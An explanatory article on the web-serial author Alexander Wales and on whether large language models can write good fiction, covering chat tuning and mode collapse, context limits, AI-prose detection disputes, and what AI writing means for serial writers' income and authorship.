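# Alexander Wales on Large Language Models and AI-Written Fiction

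## Who Alexander Wales is and what they have written about AI

Alexander Wales writes speculative fiction and publishes it mainly on the web, in instalments. Wales's best-known work is *Worth the Candle*, a fantasy novel of about 1.65 million words that ran from July 2017 to August 2021. Wales has also written about artificial intelligence, in an essay on image generators and in a prize-winning short story about leaving decisions to a machine. Large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now write fiction. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought them to the general public. Writers of long online serials had particular reason to pay attention, because they sell a steady supply of prose.

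Fantastic Fiction's *Alexander Wales*, a page in an online catalogue of novelists, describes Wales as a former programmer-for-hire and classifies the books as GameLit, fiction that borrows the rules of games.

### Rational fiction and *Worth the Candle*

Wales writes rational fiction, a genre of stories with consistent rules and characters who solve problems by reasoning the reader can follow. The best-known example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Many of the genre's readers gather on r/rational, a Reddit forum.

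The hero of *Worth the Candle* is Juniper, a teenager from Kansas who runs tabletop role-playing games for friends. He wakes in Aerb, a world drawn largely from his old campaigns, and finds that a character sheet appears when he closes his eyes for three seconds. TV Tropes, a wiki of storytelling devices, describes an episode that illustrates the genre. Juniper discovers that one school of magic, pushed to its maximum, makes any temporary effect last for as long as he can stay awake. He uses it to extend the effect of a magic tattoo that protects his party from all damage for six seconds, then adds a second tattoo that removes his need for sleep. The combination would make him permanently invulnerable, but tattoo magic then stops working.

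That follows from a law the story has already laid down for Aerb, the "exclusionary principle", under which any magic or technology that threatens to upend the world stops working outside a small zone. In a looser fantasy, the same thing would be the author rescuing the plot. The law also explains why nobody has already used all this magic to conquer or wreck the place, a question attentive fantasy readers tend to ask. Wales is just as strict about people. Juniper's rising statistics change his mind and values as well as his body, and the rush of pleasure at each new level grows until he is an addict.

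A later serial, *This Used to Be About Dungeons*, is gentler. TV Tropes describes it as a completed slice-of-life story about Alfric, a young man who comes to a remote village to recruit a party for exploring dungeons and finds companions with troubles of their own.

### How a web serial is made and paid for

A web serial is published chapter by chapter, usually while the author is still writing it. *Worth the Candle* appeared on Archive of Our Own, a volunteer-run library of fan and original fiction, and on Royal Road, a site that specialises in serials. Both are free to read, so any income has to come from elsewhere. HPMOR Podcast's *Not Everything Is A Clue*, an episode of a readers' podcast about the serial, directs listeners to Wales's page on Patreon, a service through which readers pay a creator a regular sum. Serial writers commonly offer Patreon backers early access. For example,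 *The Third Place*, an author's newsletter, announced that another writer's serial, *The Thirteenth God*, would be published in full on Royal Road and that Patreon backers could read it early.

This kind of income depends on regularly publishing new chapters. *Worth the Candle* ran to 254 chapters in about four years, an average of roughly five chapters a month at 6,500 words each, or 34,000 words a month. That is about the length of an ordinary novel every three months. Conventional publication came later, and Fantastic Fiction lists two volumes from 2022 and a third from 2023.

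Readers of such a serial study it closely enough to notice contradictions. The podcast episode covers four chapters, links to a fan's character sheet and a list of predictions, and sets three more chapters for the following week. These readers have also read the early chapters by the time the author reaches the late ones, so the author can hardly rewrite the beginning quietly to fit the end. The writer of *The Thirteenth Rib* described the resulting problem in a conversation published by Strange Horizons, a magazine of speculative fiction. Some details planted in the current book might become important only a book or two later, the writer said, but the book still had to resolve enough that readers would not feel cheated.

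*Worth the Candle* is full of details that become important much later. Brown paper bags first come up as something found in grocery stores, then as a joke about how to get past an unbeatable villain. Much later, they are essential to capturing another monster, the Cannibal, who ends his rampage if someone puts a paper bag over his head. A human or AI writing the capture scene has to know about the earlier joke.

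### How a language model writes

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "The dragon opened its", the words "mouth" and "eyes" might share most of the probability, and "umbrella" would get almost none. A chapter takes thousands of these steps. Many recent models write out some reasoning in the same way before they write the answer.

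A base model is an LLM trained only to continue text. If you give it the first page of a hard-boiled detective novel, it will continue in that voice, whether the writing is good or bad. If you give it a question, it may well reply with more questions, because questions often come in lists. A chat-tuned model, such as ChatGPT, is trained further to answer requests helpfully. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second program learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the developers then adjust the LLM to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

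This can make fiction monotonous. Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two openings for a story, and raters prefer the first in 73 percent of comparisons. The usual scoring formula gives the first opening a score one point higher. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each opening by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying. If β is 0.25, the first opening becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as the second. The raters' moderate preference has led the model to write the first opening 98 times in 100.

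This narrowing of a model's output to a few favoured styles, names and plots is called mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the website of the essayist Gwern Branwen, describes it as a side effect of preference training that goes well beyond the assistant's manner the training is meant to produce. The symptoms it lists include prose that all sounds alike and models that refuse to write poems without rhyme. Another page on the site, *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, accepts that chatbot prose is awful but attributes this to the tuning, and argues that writers mistake the chatbot's style for the limit of what LLMs can do. Whether or not that is right, a verdict on "AI writing" is hard to interpret without knowing which model the critic used, and when.

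Length is the other constraint for a serial. A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. English prose averages about four tokens for every three words, so *Worth the Candle* is about 2.2 million tokens long. The GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI offered to developers in early 2023 had a window of about 4,000 tokens, or 3,000 words, which is less than half of an average chapter. By 2025 several commercial models had windows of a million tokens, which is still less than half of the book. A model can also fail to use a detail that is within its window.

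The standard remedy is to keep notes, such as summaries of earlier chapters or a file on each character, which the software places in the context window when they seem relevant. Human authors do something similar. Wales has published reference works on Aerb that go well beyond the novel, including a general description of the world, published in 2019, and a 2023 guide to sixty-seven of its exclusion zones. But notes only preserve what seemed important when somebody made them, so a summary of the chapter with the paper-bag joke would very likely leave out the paper bag.

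### The essay on AI art and "The Oracle and the Agent"

The available record of Wales's commentary on AI contains one essay, on image generators, and no dated post or comment about ChatGPT or any other language model. The essay, *The AI art apocalypse*, begins with a picture made by Midjourney, a program that turns written descriptions into images. The description consisted only of the word "wildfire" and an aspect ratio. The essay probably dates from the second half of 2022, since Midjourney opened to the public that July and Wales already called it pretty good, though far from the state of the art.

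Wales expected that, over the next few years, programs of this kind would make comparable art available in seconds for pennies and affect almost every part of life in which people see pictures. Wales was right about the speed and price. The essay's larger purpose was to collect the arguments about AI art in one place, partly because Wales thought some of them "aren't actually arguments at all".

Wales was also writing as a user, and planned to put such images beside their own prose and worldbuilding. It is easy to see why someone who gives chapters away would do this, since a free chapter may never earn back the cost of commissioned illustration. Text is different because the machine makes the same thing the serial writer sells, so Wales's welcome for generated pictures is weak evidence of what they think of generated prose.

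Wales's fiction deals with AI more directly. "The Oracle and the Agent" won the $1,000 second prize in the 2023 AI Fables contest, which drew between 33 and 40 submissions in about two months. The $1,500 first prize went to Richard Ngo's "The King and the Golem", a story about how hard it is to justify trusting anyone or anything. Wales's story starts, in a sense, with the opposite problem of trust that comes too easily.

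The title pairs two terms from the study of AI risk. An oracle is a system that only answers questions, and an agent is one that acts. The story was not yet public when the judges announced the prizes, but their comments outlined its plot. A machine makes better decisions than people do, and people find it easy to defer to it. Each decision is reasonable by itself and does more good than harm, but small mistakes and inconsistencies in policy lead to calamity. The judges praised how the story showed both the ease of deferring and the calamity that results.

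The machine in that outline need not be hostile, or even especially bad at its job, unlike the computer in the familiar story that turns on its makers. Small, tolerable errors add up to a disaster in the fable, somewhat as Juniper in *Worth the Candle* stacks small, permitted effects until they amount to invulnerability. Since the contest asked for fables, the disaster is better read as a warning than as Wales's prediction.

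## Whether language models can write good fiction

No verdict from Wales on machine-written prose is on record, so the judgements here come from other writers of online fiction. Several of them think a recent model can write a good page. They disagree about why so many of those pages sound alike and about what happens when the pages have to work together as a book.

### Sentences and scenes

The reviewer recordcrash makes one of the fuller complaints about LLM prose in *How to Identify AI-Written Web Fiction*, an essay from late 2025. Recordcrash has no moral objection to machine-written stories and uses ChatGPT to catch grammatical mistakes. Recordcrash writes that nobody would have read long LLM fiction for fun before OpenAI released GPT-4o in mid-2024, but that a year later the best models could write opening chapters that regularly fooled readers.

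The essay reproduces a passage from *Making Waves*, a web story that the reviewer believes a model wrote. In it, a godlike narrator falls out of the known world into a void. The narrator twice rejects one description before offering another: "The pull from the deep was no current. It was a summons", and, a few lines later, the narrator's senses "did not just fail; they were inverted". The void is alive and hungry, its silence is a weight, it has no dimensions, and it is also a geometry of madness and a wound. The reviewer found this pile of images evocative "for a hot second" and then thought it was trying too hard.

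Very little happens in the passage. The narrator falls into the void and cannot perceive anything, and each image restates that. The images are also inconsistent, since the narrator's senses are described as inverted rather than lost but are gone by the next paragraph. For readers of rational fiction, this is worse than purple prose, because they expect to work out how a character might escape and can't if the void has no definite properties. In *Worth the Candle*, by contrast, Juniper's tattoo protects his party for six seconds, which is specific enough for readers to work out a plan.

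Other habits on the reviewer's list include descriptions in groups of three and curt dialogue that keeps ending on a small cliffhanger. Writers can edit some of this out, but removing the obvious signs may leave the pattern in place. recordcrash wrote a short parody of chatbot prose, asked GPT-5.1 to rewrite it for a fiction magazine, and then asked for simpler language. One line of the parody used a dash to contrast a false description of the style with the true one. The rewrite dropped the dash but kept the contrast, spreading it over two sentences. Because the parody supplied the pattern, the test is weak evidence of what GPT-5.1 would write unprompted, but it does show why searching a story for dashes is a poor way to detect AI-written fiction.

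The reviewer's sample is also biased in a way that is hard to correct. The reviewer recognises machine-written stories by these habits, so a machine-written story without them would pass as human and be left out. The authorship of the stories in the sample is also uncertain. The writer of *Hopemaxxing*, one of the suspected stories, says that they write every chapter in Brazilian Portuguese and use AI only to translate. The reviewer guesses that GPT-5.1 produced the stories, but admits that this guess is based "purely on vibes".

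### The case against chat tuning

Gwern Branwen dislikes chatbot prose about as much as the reviewer does. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* complains of punchy lines that exhaust the reader by alternating between statement and negation, even where the most notorious phrases are missing. Its case against the tuning starts from the point that bad chatbot fiction sets only a lower bound on a model's ability. A good sample proves that a model can write well, but a bad sample doesn't prove that it can't, because a different prompt or kind of training might have produced something better.

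Gwern goes further and infers that the underlying model must be much better than its tuned version, since developers have worked hard to make it bland and the results are still no worse than hacky. The tuned output alone doesn't show this, because it sets only a lower bound, and the underlying model could be slightly better or far better. A comparison across generations supports the inference better. Gwern thinks the fiction they got from GPT-3 in June 2020, before chat tuning, still reads well, although GPT-4 is far ahead of GPT-3 at programming. If fiction had improved at the same rate, the old samples should look primitive. However, people usually publish their best samples, and Gwern is judging their own.

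When researchers asked ChatGPT for verse in the style of Walt Whitman, who mostly wrote without rhyme, it rhymed anyway, and some concluded that LLMs can't really write poetry. Gwern suspects the rhymes come from a combination of tokens that hide the spelling and sound of words from the model, preference training, and raters who like rhyme. If that is right, the rhymes show what the training rewarded but are almost no evidence of whether the model could have written free verse.

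A comment under *LLMs and Literature*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests why the style of language models narrows more widely. A base model should write common things often and rare things rarely, as its training text does. Many errors are rare, so a model pushed to avoid errors can remove many of them by moving towards whatever is most common. This is reasonable in an answer about tax law, but in fiction it also removes exact and surprising details, because they are rare too.

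A small shift of this kind compounds quickly. Suppose a scene can turn in three ways, to which the base model gives probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and tuning in effect squares those numbers and rescales them to add up to 100. The most common turn rises to about 66 percent, which a reader of one scene would hardly notice. But over ten such choices, the chance of getting the most common turn every time rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 66.

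The narrowing is easiest to see in characters' names. In *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels*, an experiment by AI Central, a newsletter that promotes AI fiction, the experimenter asked the chatbot Grok which names AI most often gives its protagonists. Grok answered Chen and Martinez, and those became the names of the leads in a novel called *Precinct 99*.

The reviewer lists different causes. One is that "base" models are very bad at avoiding the most predictable text, which seems to contradict the LessWrong comment. Part of the disagreement may be about how the software picks words. If it picks each token in proportion to the probability a base model assigns, it will often pick one that isn't the most likely. If it always picks the most likely token, any model will be predictable, whether or not it has been tuned. The reviewer also suspects that OpenAI trains on sample stories by a small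 pool of mediocre writers, and that AI companies favour short sentences because long outputs cost them money, but the essay gives no evidence for either suspicion.

The review's best observation is that once a few clichés have entered a story, the model generates more text to match, and the story settles into what the reviewer calls droning. A bad human writer will usually notice the repetition and ease off. When the reviewer asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to simplify a sample it had just written, even the model's written reasoning picked up the sample's clipped contrasts.

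Chat tuning can't fully explain this, because a base model continuing a clichéd chapter should produce another clichéd chapter. Removing the tuning would probably reduce the sameness between stories more than the repetition within one. That repetition is worst in serials, where old chapters become the prompt for new ones.

People have tried to get around the tuning. Gwern's *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* describes a trick called anti-examples. The user gives the model a good passage and asks for editing suggestions, which turn it into typical chatbot prose. The user then reverses the pair, putting the chatbot version first, to show the model how to turn bad prose into good. Another developer, Eliot, trained a small literary model called waffler-1 to prove that poor tuning is the problem, and reports that its poetry and prose are significantly more interesting than those of Claude Opus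 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Eliot is the only source for this comparison and doesn't plan to release the model.

Gwern suspects that such abilities have been growing unnoticed. A freely available base model, combined with a better way of sampling from it, might then suddenly do to writing what the image generator Stable Diffusion did to illustration. The narrowing has continued past the models of 2025. Gwern's *‘fiction by AI’ tag*, an index of links, has a 2026 entry by Maz with the description "Mode-Collapse Kills a Multi-Agent RPG Game's Creativity". The index also includes a contest from that year called Unslop.

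### Comparisons of short pieces

If tuning spoils the prose, further training on good prose should repair it. Researchers tested roughly this by asking expert human writers and LLMs to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Humans and models wrote excerpts of 200 to 450 words from the same prompt. In one version of the test the models had only the prompt, and in the other the researchers first trained them on the author's complete works.

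Educated lay readers often preferred the AI's writing when it was given only a prompt, one of the researchers said in an interview in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026). After the extra training, judges with graduate degrees in creative writing also shifted towards the AI's writing.

This is the best evidence for Gwern's side because it shows that training can change what experts dislike about chatbot prose. But the improvement could have come either from undoing the blandness or from training on thousands of pages by one excellent writer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Imitation is also easier than invention, since the original author has already found the voice. And the longest excerpts were about seven percent as long as an average chapter of *Worth the Candle*.

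*Experiments With Sonnet 4.5′s Fiction* describes a less formal trial by a fiction writer, with a similar result. The writer had guessed that LLMs would take about a year to overtake them, and their first attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, left them with a poor opinion of its fiction. Then they put everything they had ever written into the context window and asked for a story in the same style, with attention to what was funny and moving. They found the result "good enough to be mildly dispiriting", with a much better grasp of humour than earlier models had shown, and began to doubt that they had a year. The model was the same both times but the prompt was different, so a critic's verdict on Sonnet 4.5 would be hard to use without knowing what prompt the critic used.

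Another test asked readers which of eight stories came from ChatGPT 5. AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* reports that neither average readers nor authors who avoid AI could tell. Two authors who use AI regularly did much better, classifying seven of the eight correctly. Somebody guessing at random would get at least seven right only about 3.5 percent of the time, so familiarity with the tools probably helps. But the sample was only two people, and the newsletter has an interest in the result.

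Whether readers can tell AI stories from human ones is also a weak test of quality, because they could fail just as easily if all eight stories were dull. The two experienced users' success fits the reviewer's claim that anyone who has read one long AI story will recognise the next by how it sounds. Readers who like the style at first may therefore tire of it, though the reviewer fears that people will come to enjoy the droning and imitate it on purpose.

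### Plots and whole books

The tuning argument is less helpful for rational plots, which depend on consequences. *Creative writing with LLMs, part 1*, whose author co-writes fiction with Claude, describes Claude as pretty good at worldbuilding when someone thinks to ask about a particular thing. Without such a question, Claude usually comes up with few implications that aren't obvious.

In rational fiction, much of the invention lies in thinking of the right question. Juniper's scheme for permanent invulnerability depends on noticing that two kinds of magic could be combined. A model might well work out the result if a person asked what happens when they are combined, but thinking to combine them is harder.

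The same writer reports that Claude keeps track of details quite well, but adds that they write a large share of the text themselves, which keeps reminding Claude of the setting and the characters' voices. They expect Claude would do much worse alone.

The three novels from AI Central are examples of what a language model writes on its own. Grok generated the character sheets, setting, style guide and full outline with minimal direction. The software then repeated the same steps for each chapter. It found the next chapter in the outline, pulled in the last 2,000 words of the book for continuity, and generated a more detailed plan of the scene. It then drafted the chapter from that plan, critiqued the draft and rewrote it.

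The loop can finish a book, but when it writes a new chapter it sees only the last two thousand words of the story, less than a third of an average chapter of *Worth the Candle*. Anything older reaches the new chapter only through the outline and the other notes. A joke about a paper bag would survive if the outline had planned its return from the start, but a joke that first appeared during drafting would be lost within a chapter. The critique step can't recover it, because it doesn't see the old chapter either.

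These books are weak evidence of the best prose a model can write, because the experimenter deliberately asked for the most typical AI style. AI Central says elsewhere that people and AI have already produced very good long works together, and gives three examples, all its own productions.

Larger context windows should ease the memory problem, and the models in these trials are already old. Having the model summarise its work and start again from the summary is less promising. As recordcrash points out, this can work for non-fiction tasks, but fiction can rarely be compressed without losing its consistency.

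The same reviewer used to decide whether a serial was worth reading by trying three chapters. This worked because a person who could write three competent, consistent chapters could usually write a fourth. A model can pass that test and then ruin everything that follows, so a good 400-word excerpt, or even a good opening, is much weaker evidence of how good chapter 200 will be when the author is a model than when the author is human.

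## What AI writing tools mean for serial writers and authorship

If models learn to sustain quality over a long story, web serial writers have more to lose than most writers. Wales wrote a short story about this, "Eager Readers in Your Area!", set after an "AI revolution" in fiction. On 15 March 2023, simmering octagon, a member of the discussion site MetaFilter, quoted the story's opening in a post also titled *Eager Readers in Your Area!* (2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4 only the day before, so Wales almost certainly wrote the story with weaker models in mind.

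In the story's opening, nobody wants the sort of fiction that people used to post by the thousand on Wattpad, Archive of Our Own and Royal Road. The sites tried to admit only human work, but anyone could get a model, and the AI "didn't leave many fingerprints". Charlotte then sees an advertisement on Royal Road that repeats the story's title, a parody of spam promising lonely people a date nearby. The MetaFilter member jenfullmoon understood the story to describe a future in which writers pay people to read their work, the reverse of Patreon.

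Wales had published on two of those three sites. The opening describes the change as the end of a relationship between writers and readers and doesn't mention lost income. Writers on MetaFilter recognised the fear. One, potrzebie, was posting original fiction on Archive of Our Own and found readers so scarce that each one seemed to be doing them a favour. Another member, novalis_dt, reported that Wales had said the latest arc of *This Used to Be About Dungeons* explored the same idea.

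Wales had already considered machine-written prose in the essay on AI art. In a passage that a commenter copied into the thread, Wales called AI prose "probably coming, just not really here yet". Wales then imagined hearing that the next year would bring a million times as much work as already existed, made to order in a thousandth of the time and with no real human involved. The thought gave Wales "a feeling of existential despair", as though somebody were ripping out a cornerstone of Wales's identity. Wales planned to use generated pictures but evidently found the technology distressing.

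The forecast about prose had come true by 2025, when AI stories were fooling readers of web fiction. The millionfold increase is part of the imagined announcement, not a forecast. The short story gives no date or odds either, but later events can test two of its assumptions: that AI fiction leaves few traces and that readers will abandon human authors for it. Wales has no statement on record about using a language model for their own fiction, and no forecast of what serial writers will earn.

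### Whether readers can tell

In May 2025 recordcrash read *Sacrificial hero blessed by primordial luck*, a fan fiction based on the Percy Jackson novels, and found something odd about it, but suspected that a model had written it only after reading *Hopemaxxing*, another story by the same writer. The giveaway was the rhythm, in which long, ponderous similes alternated with tiny sentences made of clichés. A novice would be unlikely to keep repeating the same patterns. The reviewer also noticed that AI chapters tend to look blocky, with dialogue, exposition and narration in separate slabs.

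Readers can learn to spot these signs, but recordcrash, an experienced reviewer, needed two stories to do it, and the signs are becoming less reliable. After two new stories in a row that seemed machine-written, recordcrash read *Subnaruto*, a crossover the reviewer thinks a human wrote. Yet when a new voice arrives in that story, the narrator first names two things the voice is not, which is a chatbot habit. A human author may have picked it up, or the reviewer may have misjudged who wrote the story.

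Some AI fiction has none of the obvious faults, and dullness is weak evidence of who wrote something. *AIs can beat human fiction writers* says one of the AI's entries in the blind flash-fiction test made sense sentence by sentence and had a well-developed motif of fire and heat, but calls it "just kind of boring".

A suspected author can also offer an explanation that readers cannot check. The writer of *Hopemaxxing*, who says AI only translates the chapters, blamed the grammar checker Grammarly for the earlier story.

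A similar dispute broke out in 2026 over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. One of the five regional winners was Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", which the literary magazine Granta published that spring. *Don't Sleep on Readers* recounts that within days, people were posting screenshots of sentences from the story on Substack and X and accusing Nazir of using AI. Granta took some of the blame in public, although *Is Flourishing Forestalled?* points out that the magazine had neither awarded nor judged the prize.

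*Opus Ipsum, the work itself* quotes several lines that readers questioned. A woman "had the kind of walking that made benches become men", and a girl "smiled like sunrise over a sink". Another line compares doing something to a treacherous bridge that carries you to a side you hadn't planned to reach. BDM, a writer on Substack, thought it read as if written by someone who doesn't know what a bridge is. People can usually see where a bridge goes, and they have to walk across it themselves. The Trinidadian author Kevin Jared Hosein, a former overall winner, called parts of Nazir's work "purely nonsensical" and the prize "dead".

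Nazir told The Observer that he has health conditions and therefore writes with speech-to-text, "followed by minimal keyboard editing". *Don't Sleep on Readers* asks whether he dictated into Microsoft Word or a chatbot, whether a generative tool cleaned up the result, and whether he is lying. If a tool did rewrite a dictated draft, some of the strange similes could be Nazir's and others the tool's, and a reader of the published story couldn't tell which were which.

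Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, also flagged two of the other four regional winners. It classified John Edward DeMicoli's *The Bastion's Shadow*, from Malta, as fully AI-generated and Sharon Aruparayil's *Mehendi Nights*, from India, as partly AI-generated. How much this proves depends on how often Pangram mistakenly flags lyrical prize fiction written by humans. If humans wrote all four stories and the program's mistakes are independent, the chance of two or more false alarms is about 1 in 1,700 with a 1 percent error rate and 18 percent with a 20 percent error rate. A low error rate on news articles or student essays wouldn't establish the rate for this kind of fiction.

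The doubts may predate 2026. Gwern's index of writing about AI fiction lists Russell's article "AI Is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", with a note identifying its subject as a 2025 winner of the same prize.

Either the accusations are right and judges of a major prize picked machine prose over human entries, or readers have publicly and wrongly accused human authors of fraud because of their similes. Both possibilities seem to support Wales's line about fingerprints. AI fiction leaves traces, but they are faint enough that experts can miss them and readers can confuse them with human oddity.

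### Suspicion and crowding out

Hugh Howey, who made his name by self-publishing the science fiction series that began with *Wool*, expects writers to be permanently suspected of using AI. In *The End of an Era*, he says he feels awful for anyone who wants to tell a story after 2026: "You will forever be doubted." He expects people who love dashes, or who learned their rhythms from Proust and sonnets, to sound like bots. Howey says self-publishing became respectable around 2014 and viable AI writing arrived around 2024, which gave writers about ten years when it was easy to reach readers but still hard to write a book.

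In a passage quoted in Shivar's *The End of an Era for Writers via Hugh Howey*, Howey grants that a model could have produced his post from a single prompt, given his years of blogging and more than 20 novels, but he adds that nothing has changed for people who write for the joy of thinking in words. That would be little comfort to someone who lives on subscriptions, or to the writers on MetaFilter. One of them, signal, who had made a few professional sales, said that you really write to have people read you.

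AI fiction could crowd out new writers by making good serials harder to find, even if readers never came to prefer it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new serials pass the three-chapter test that recordcrash used to rely on, and that 10 of those 20 stay good to the end. A reader who follows a serial that passes has an even chance of having found a good one. If 100 AI serials also pass and then fall apart, only 10 of the 120 passing serials are good, and the reader's chance drops to 1 in 12.

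The human authors in this example are as good as before, but three competent chapters no longer earn a newcomer much trust. An author who has finished a 254-chapter serial doesn't need to earn trust that way. This kind of crowding out would therefore mainly affect beginners, which fits Howey's worry about people who start now.

A writer who commented on recordcrash's essay makes nearly the same distinction. The commenter doesn't fear competition from AI, since failing to hold an audience better than generated text would be "a Skill Issue", and doubts that AI will ever make real inroads into professional publishing. But good web serials have always been hard to find without somebody to sort them, and the commenter thinks AI "makes the sea of boring stories wider".

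*LLMs and Literature* is more hopeful. It expects AI to massively increase the volume of writing and perhaps worsen the ratio of good to bad, but also to increase the total amount of good writing. Both sides could be right. If 5 of the 100 AI serials in the example were good, readers would have 15 good serials instead of 10, but a serial picked at random would have only a 1 in 8 chance of being good. *Is Flourishing Forestalled?* starts from a similar division. Its author had thought LLMs were neutral or possibly even positive for fiction writers but obviously bad for readers, and admits that these are not deep convictions.

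*Don't Sleep on Readers* argues that humans will still decide which stories survive the flood of AI-written fiction. Web fiction readers have done this partly by talking to each other. Another member of the MetaFilter thread, k3ninho, saw that this would be difficult in the future Wales imagines, because readers who each have a private supply of stories tuned to their own taste no longer share a canon to discuss. The podcast listeners who compared clues in *Worth the Candle* could only do so because they were all reading the same chapters. Readers who enjoy comparing notes like this have a reason to stay with a shared serial even if a model could write one that suits them better.

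Wales's despair and short story are closer to Howey's view than to that of anyone who welcomes the change. However, the similarity is more in mood than in forecast, because Howey is making a prediction about real writers and Wales was writing fiction.

### What readers pay for

Readers may care whether AI wrote a book even when they can't tell. Mia Ballard self-published the novel *Shy Girl*, and the publisher Hachette later cancelled its own edition amid claims that the book relied on AI. Ballard denies personally using AI and says that an acquaintance who edited the self-published version used it. In an article reproduced by Daily AI News, a writer who has used AI for a novel and thinks AI is here to stay says that readers and editors apparently didn't mind the AI use until somebody pointed it out.

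A buyer who thought a book was one person's work, and learns that it may not have been, has a complaint about what they bought as well as about the prose. The objection is therefore more than prejudice, even though the words on the page haven't changed. Even recordcrash, a reviewer who doesn't object to AI fiction as such, resents authors who hide it. He isn't sure why this matters so much, suggests "lying is bad?" and thinks the complaint might go away if the models became good enough. Readers who feel that way object mainly to deceit and wasted time, so honest labels and better stories might satisfy them.

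Others wouldn't accept even a good, honestly labelled AI story. One MetaFilter member, Didnt_do_enough, couldn't tell human from generated work in 2023 but reads for what they called "the cry from the heart", and said their moral objections would never change. It is hard to know how many readers would act on such a view, and what they pay for is better evidence than what they say. According to the title of an article in Gwern's index, people say they prefer human stories, but a new study found this "not quite true".

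In a blog post reviewing the year, the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) reported that his Patreon had been running for more than four years, that its Discord server was very active and that he had written many critiques for top-tier patrons. Patrons in the third tier and above can also download seven unpublished books, along with short stories and novellas.

These patrons are buying both Lawrence's writing and contact with him, and the two are hard to separate. A chatbot can produce a critique in seconds, but it won't be Lawrence's opinion, and the unpublished books presumably appeal to people because he wrote them. Lawrence built his audience through conventional publishing before he opened the Patreon, so his patrons show only that at least one established author still had paying readers at the end of 2025. Whether an unknown serial writer can still attract a first hundred patrons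 is unclear, as is whether readers will desert writers the way they do in Wales's story.

Early access, the usual reward for backing a serial, looks more vulnerable to AI. Someone who pays to read ten chapters ahead is paying to get text sooner, and a model can produce text faster than any writer. But one reader, commenting under recordcrash's essay, asked whether a favourite fan-fiction writer would update faster with an LLM. That reader still wanted the extra chapters to come from a particular writer.

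### AI assistance and authorship

That reader might be happy with what Joanna Penn has called the "AI-Assisted Artisan Author". Penn introduced the idea in May 2023 on a website and podcast for writers (The Creative Penn, 2023). Penn thought authors were talking too much about high output, copyright and the fear of losing the human side of the work, and wanted them to be curious about how they could use the tools while keeping their humanity at the core of their books. On the site's general page about AI, Penn predicts that authors who embrace new tools will be able to take advantage of change.

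This is compatible with readers paying for a person, as long as the book is still that person's work. It is hard to decide when it no longer is. Hardly anyone would count recordcrash's use of ChatGPT to check grammar as machine writing. If the writer of *Hopemaxxing* is telling the truth, a human invented that serial's plot and wrote every sentence of the Portuguese original, but a model produced every sentence of the English version.

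In September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service began requiring authors to declare AI-generated text, including translations, even if they had edited it heavily. They didn't have to declare using AI to brainstorm or edit their own words. The declarations went to Amazon and weren't shown to readers deciding whether to buy a book.

In the MetaFilter thread, njohnson23 took a stricter view of authorship, arguing that someone who pays an artist $1,000 for a painting of a horse has only bought a painting, while the artist is expressing something. Typing a request into a program is, in njohnson23's view, the same kind of act, except that no artist is involved. Another member, Kadin2048, replied that photography probably put many engravers and portrait painters out of work, and critics feared it would trivialise art, but photographers went on to make expressive work with a machine.

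The comparison with photography fits some uses of AI better than others. A photographer chooses where to stand, what to leave out of the frame and when to press the button. Wales generated his picture of a wildfire from one word and an aspect ratio, so he made almost none of the choices himself. Someone who plans a long serial, rejects most of what a model drafts and rewrites the rest makes thousands of choices and has a much better claim to be its author.

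*LLMs and Literature* argues that literature doesn't require one human mind trying to communicate with another, and that literary value depends much less on an author's intentions than critics assume. Even if a single page can move readers without an author, a serial writer could still be in trouble, because a subscription normally has to be paid to somebody.

Whether AI assistance becomes ordinary also depends on whether it helps. *LLMs Were Mostly (But Not Entirely) Useless at Extra-Textual Tasks* describes Freddie deBoer's attempts to use LLMs for supporting work on a novel begun in late summer 2025. DeBoer paid for both Claude and ChatGPT because readers kept insisting that the free versions weren't a fair test, but was still largely disappointed. The models' answers about subjects deBoer already knew well were often "profoundly goofy".

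The models deBoer used are now more than a year old, and the writer who co-writes fiction with Claude found it useful for worldbuilding when asked the right question. Their experiences may differ because they used the models for different tasks. A novelist can make a wrong answer about an invented kingdom part of the story, but a wrong answer about a real place or profession puts a mistake in the novel, and a novelist who had to ask is unlikely to catch it.
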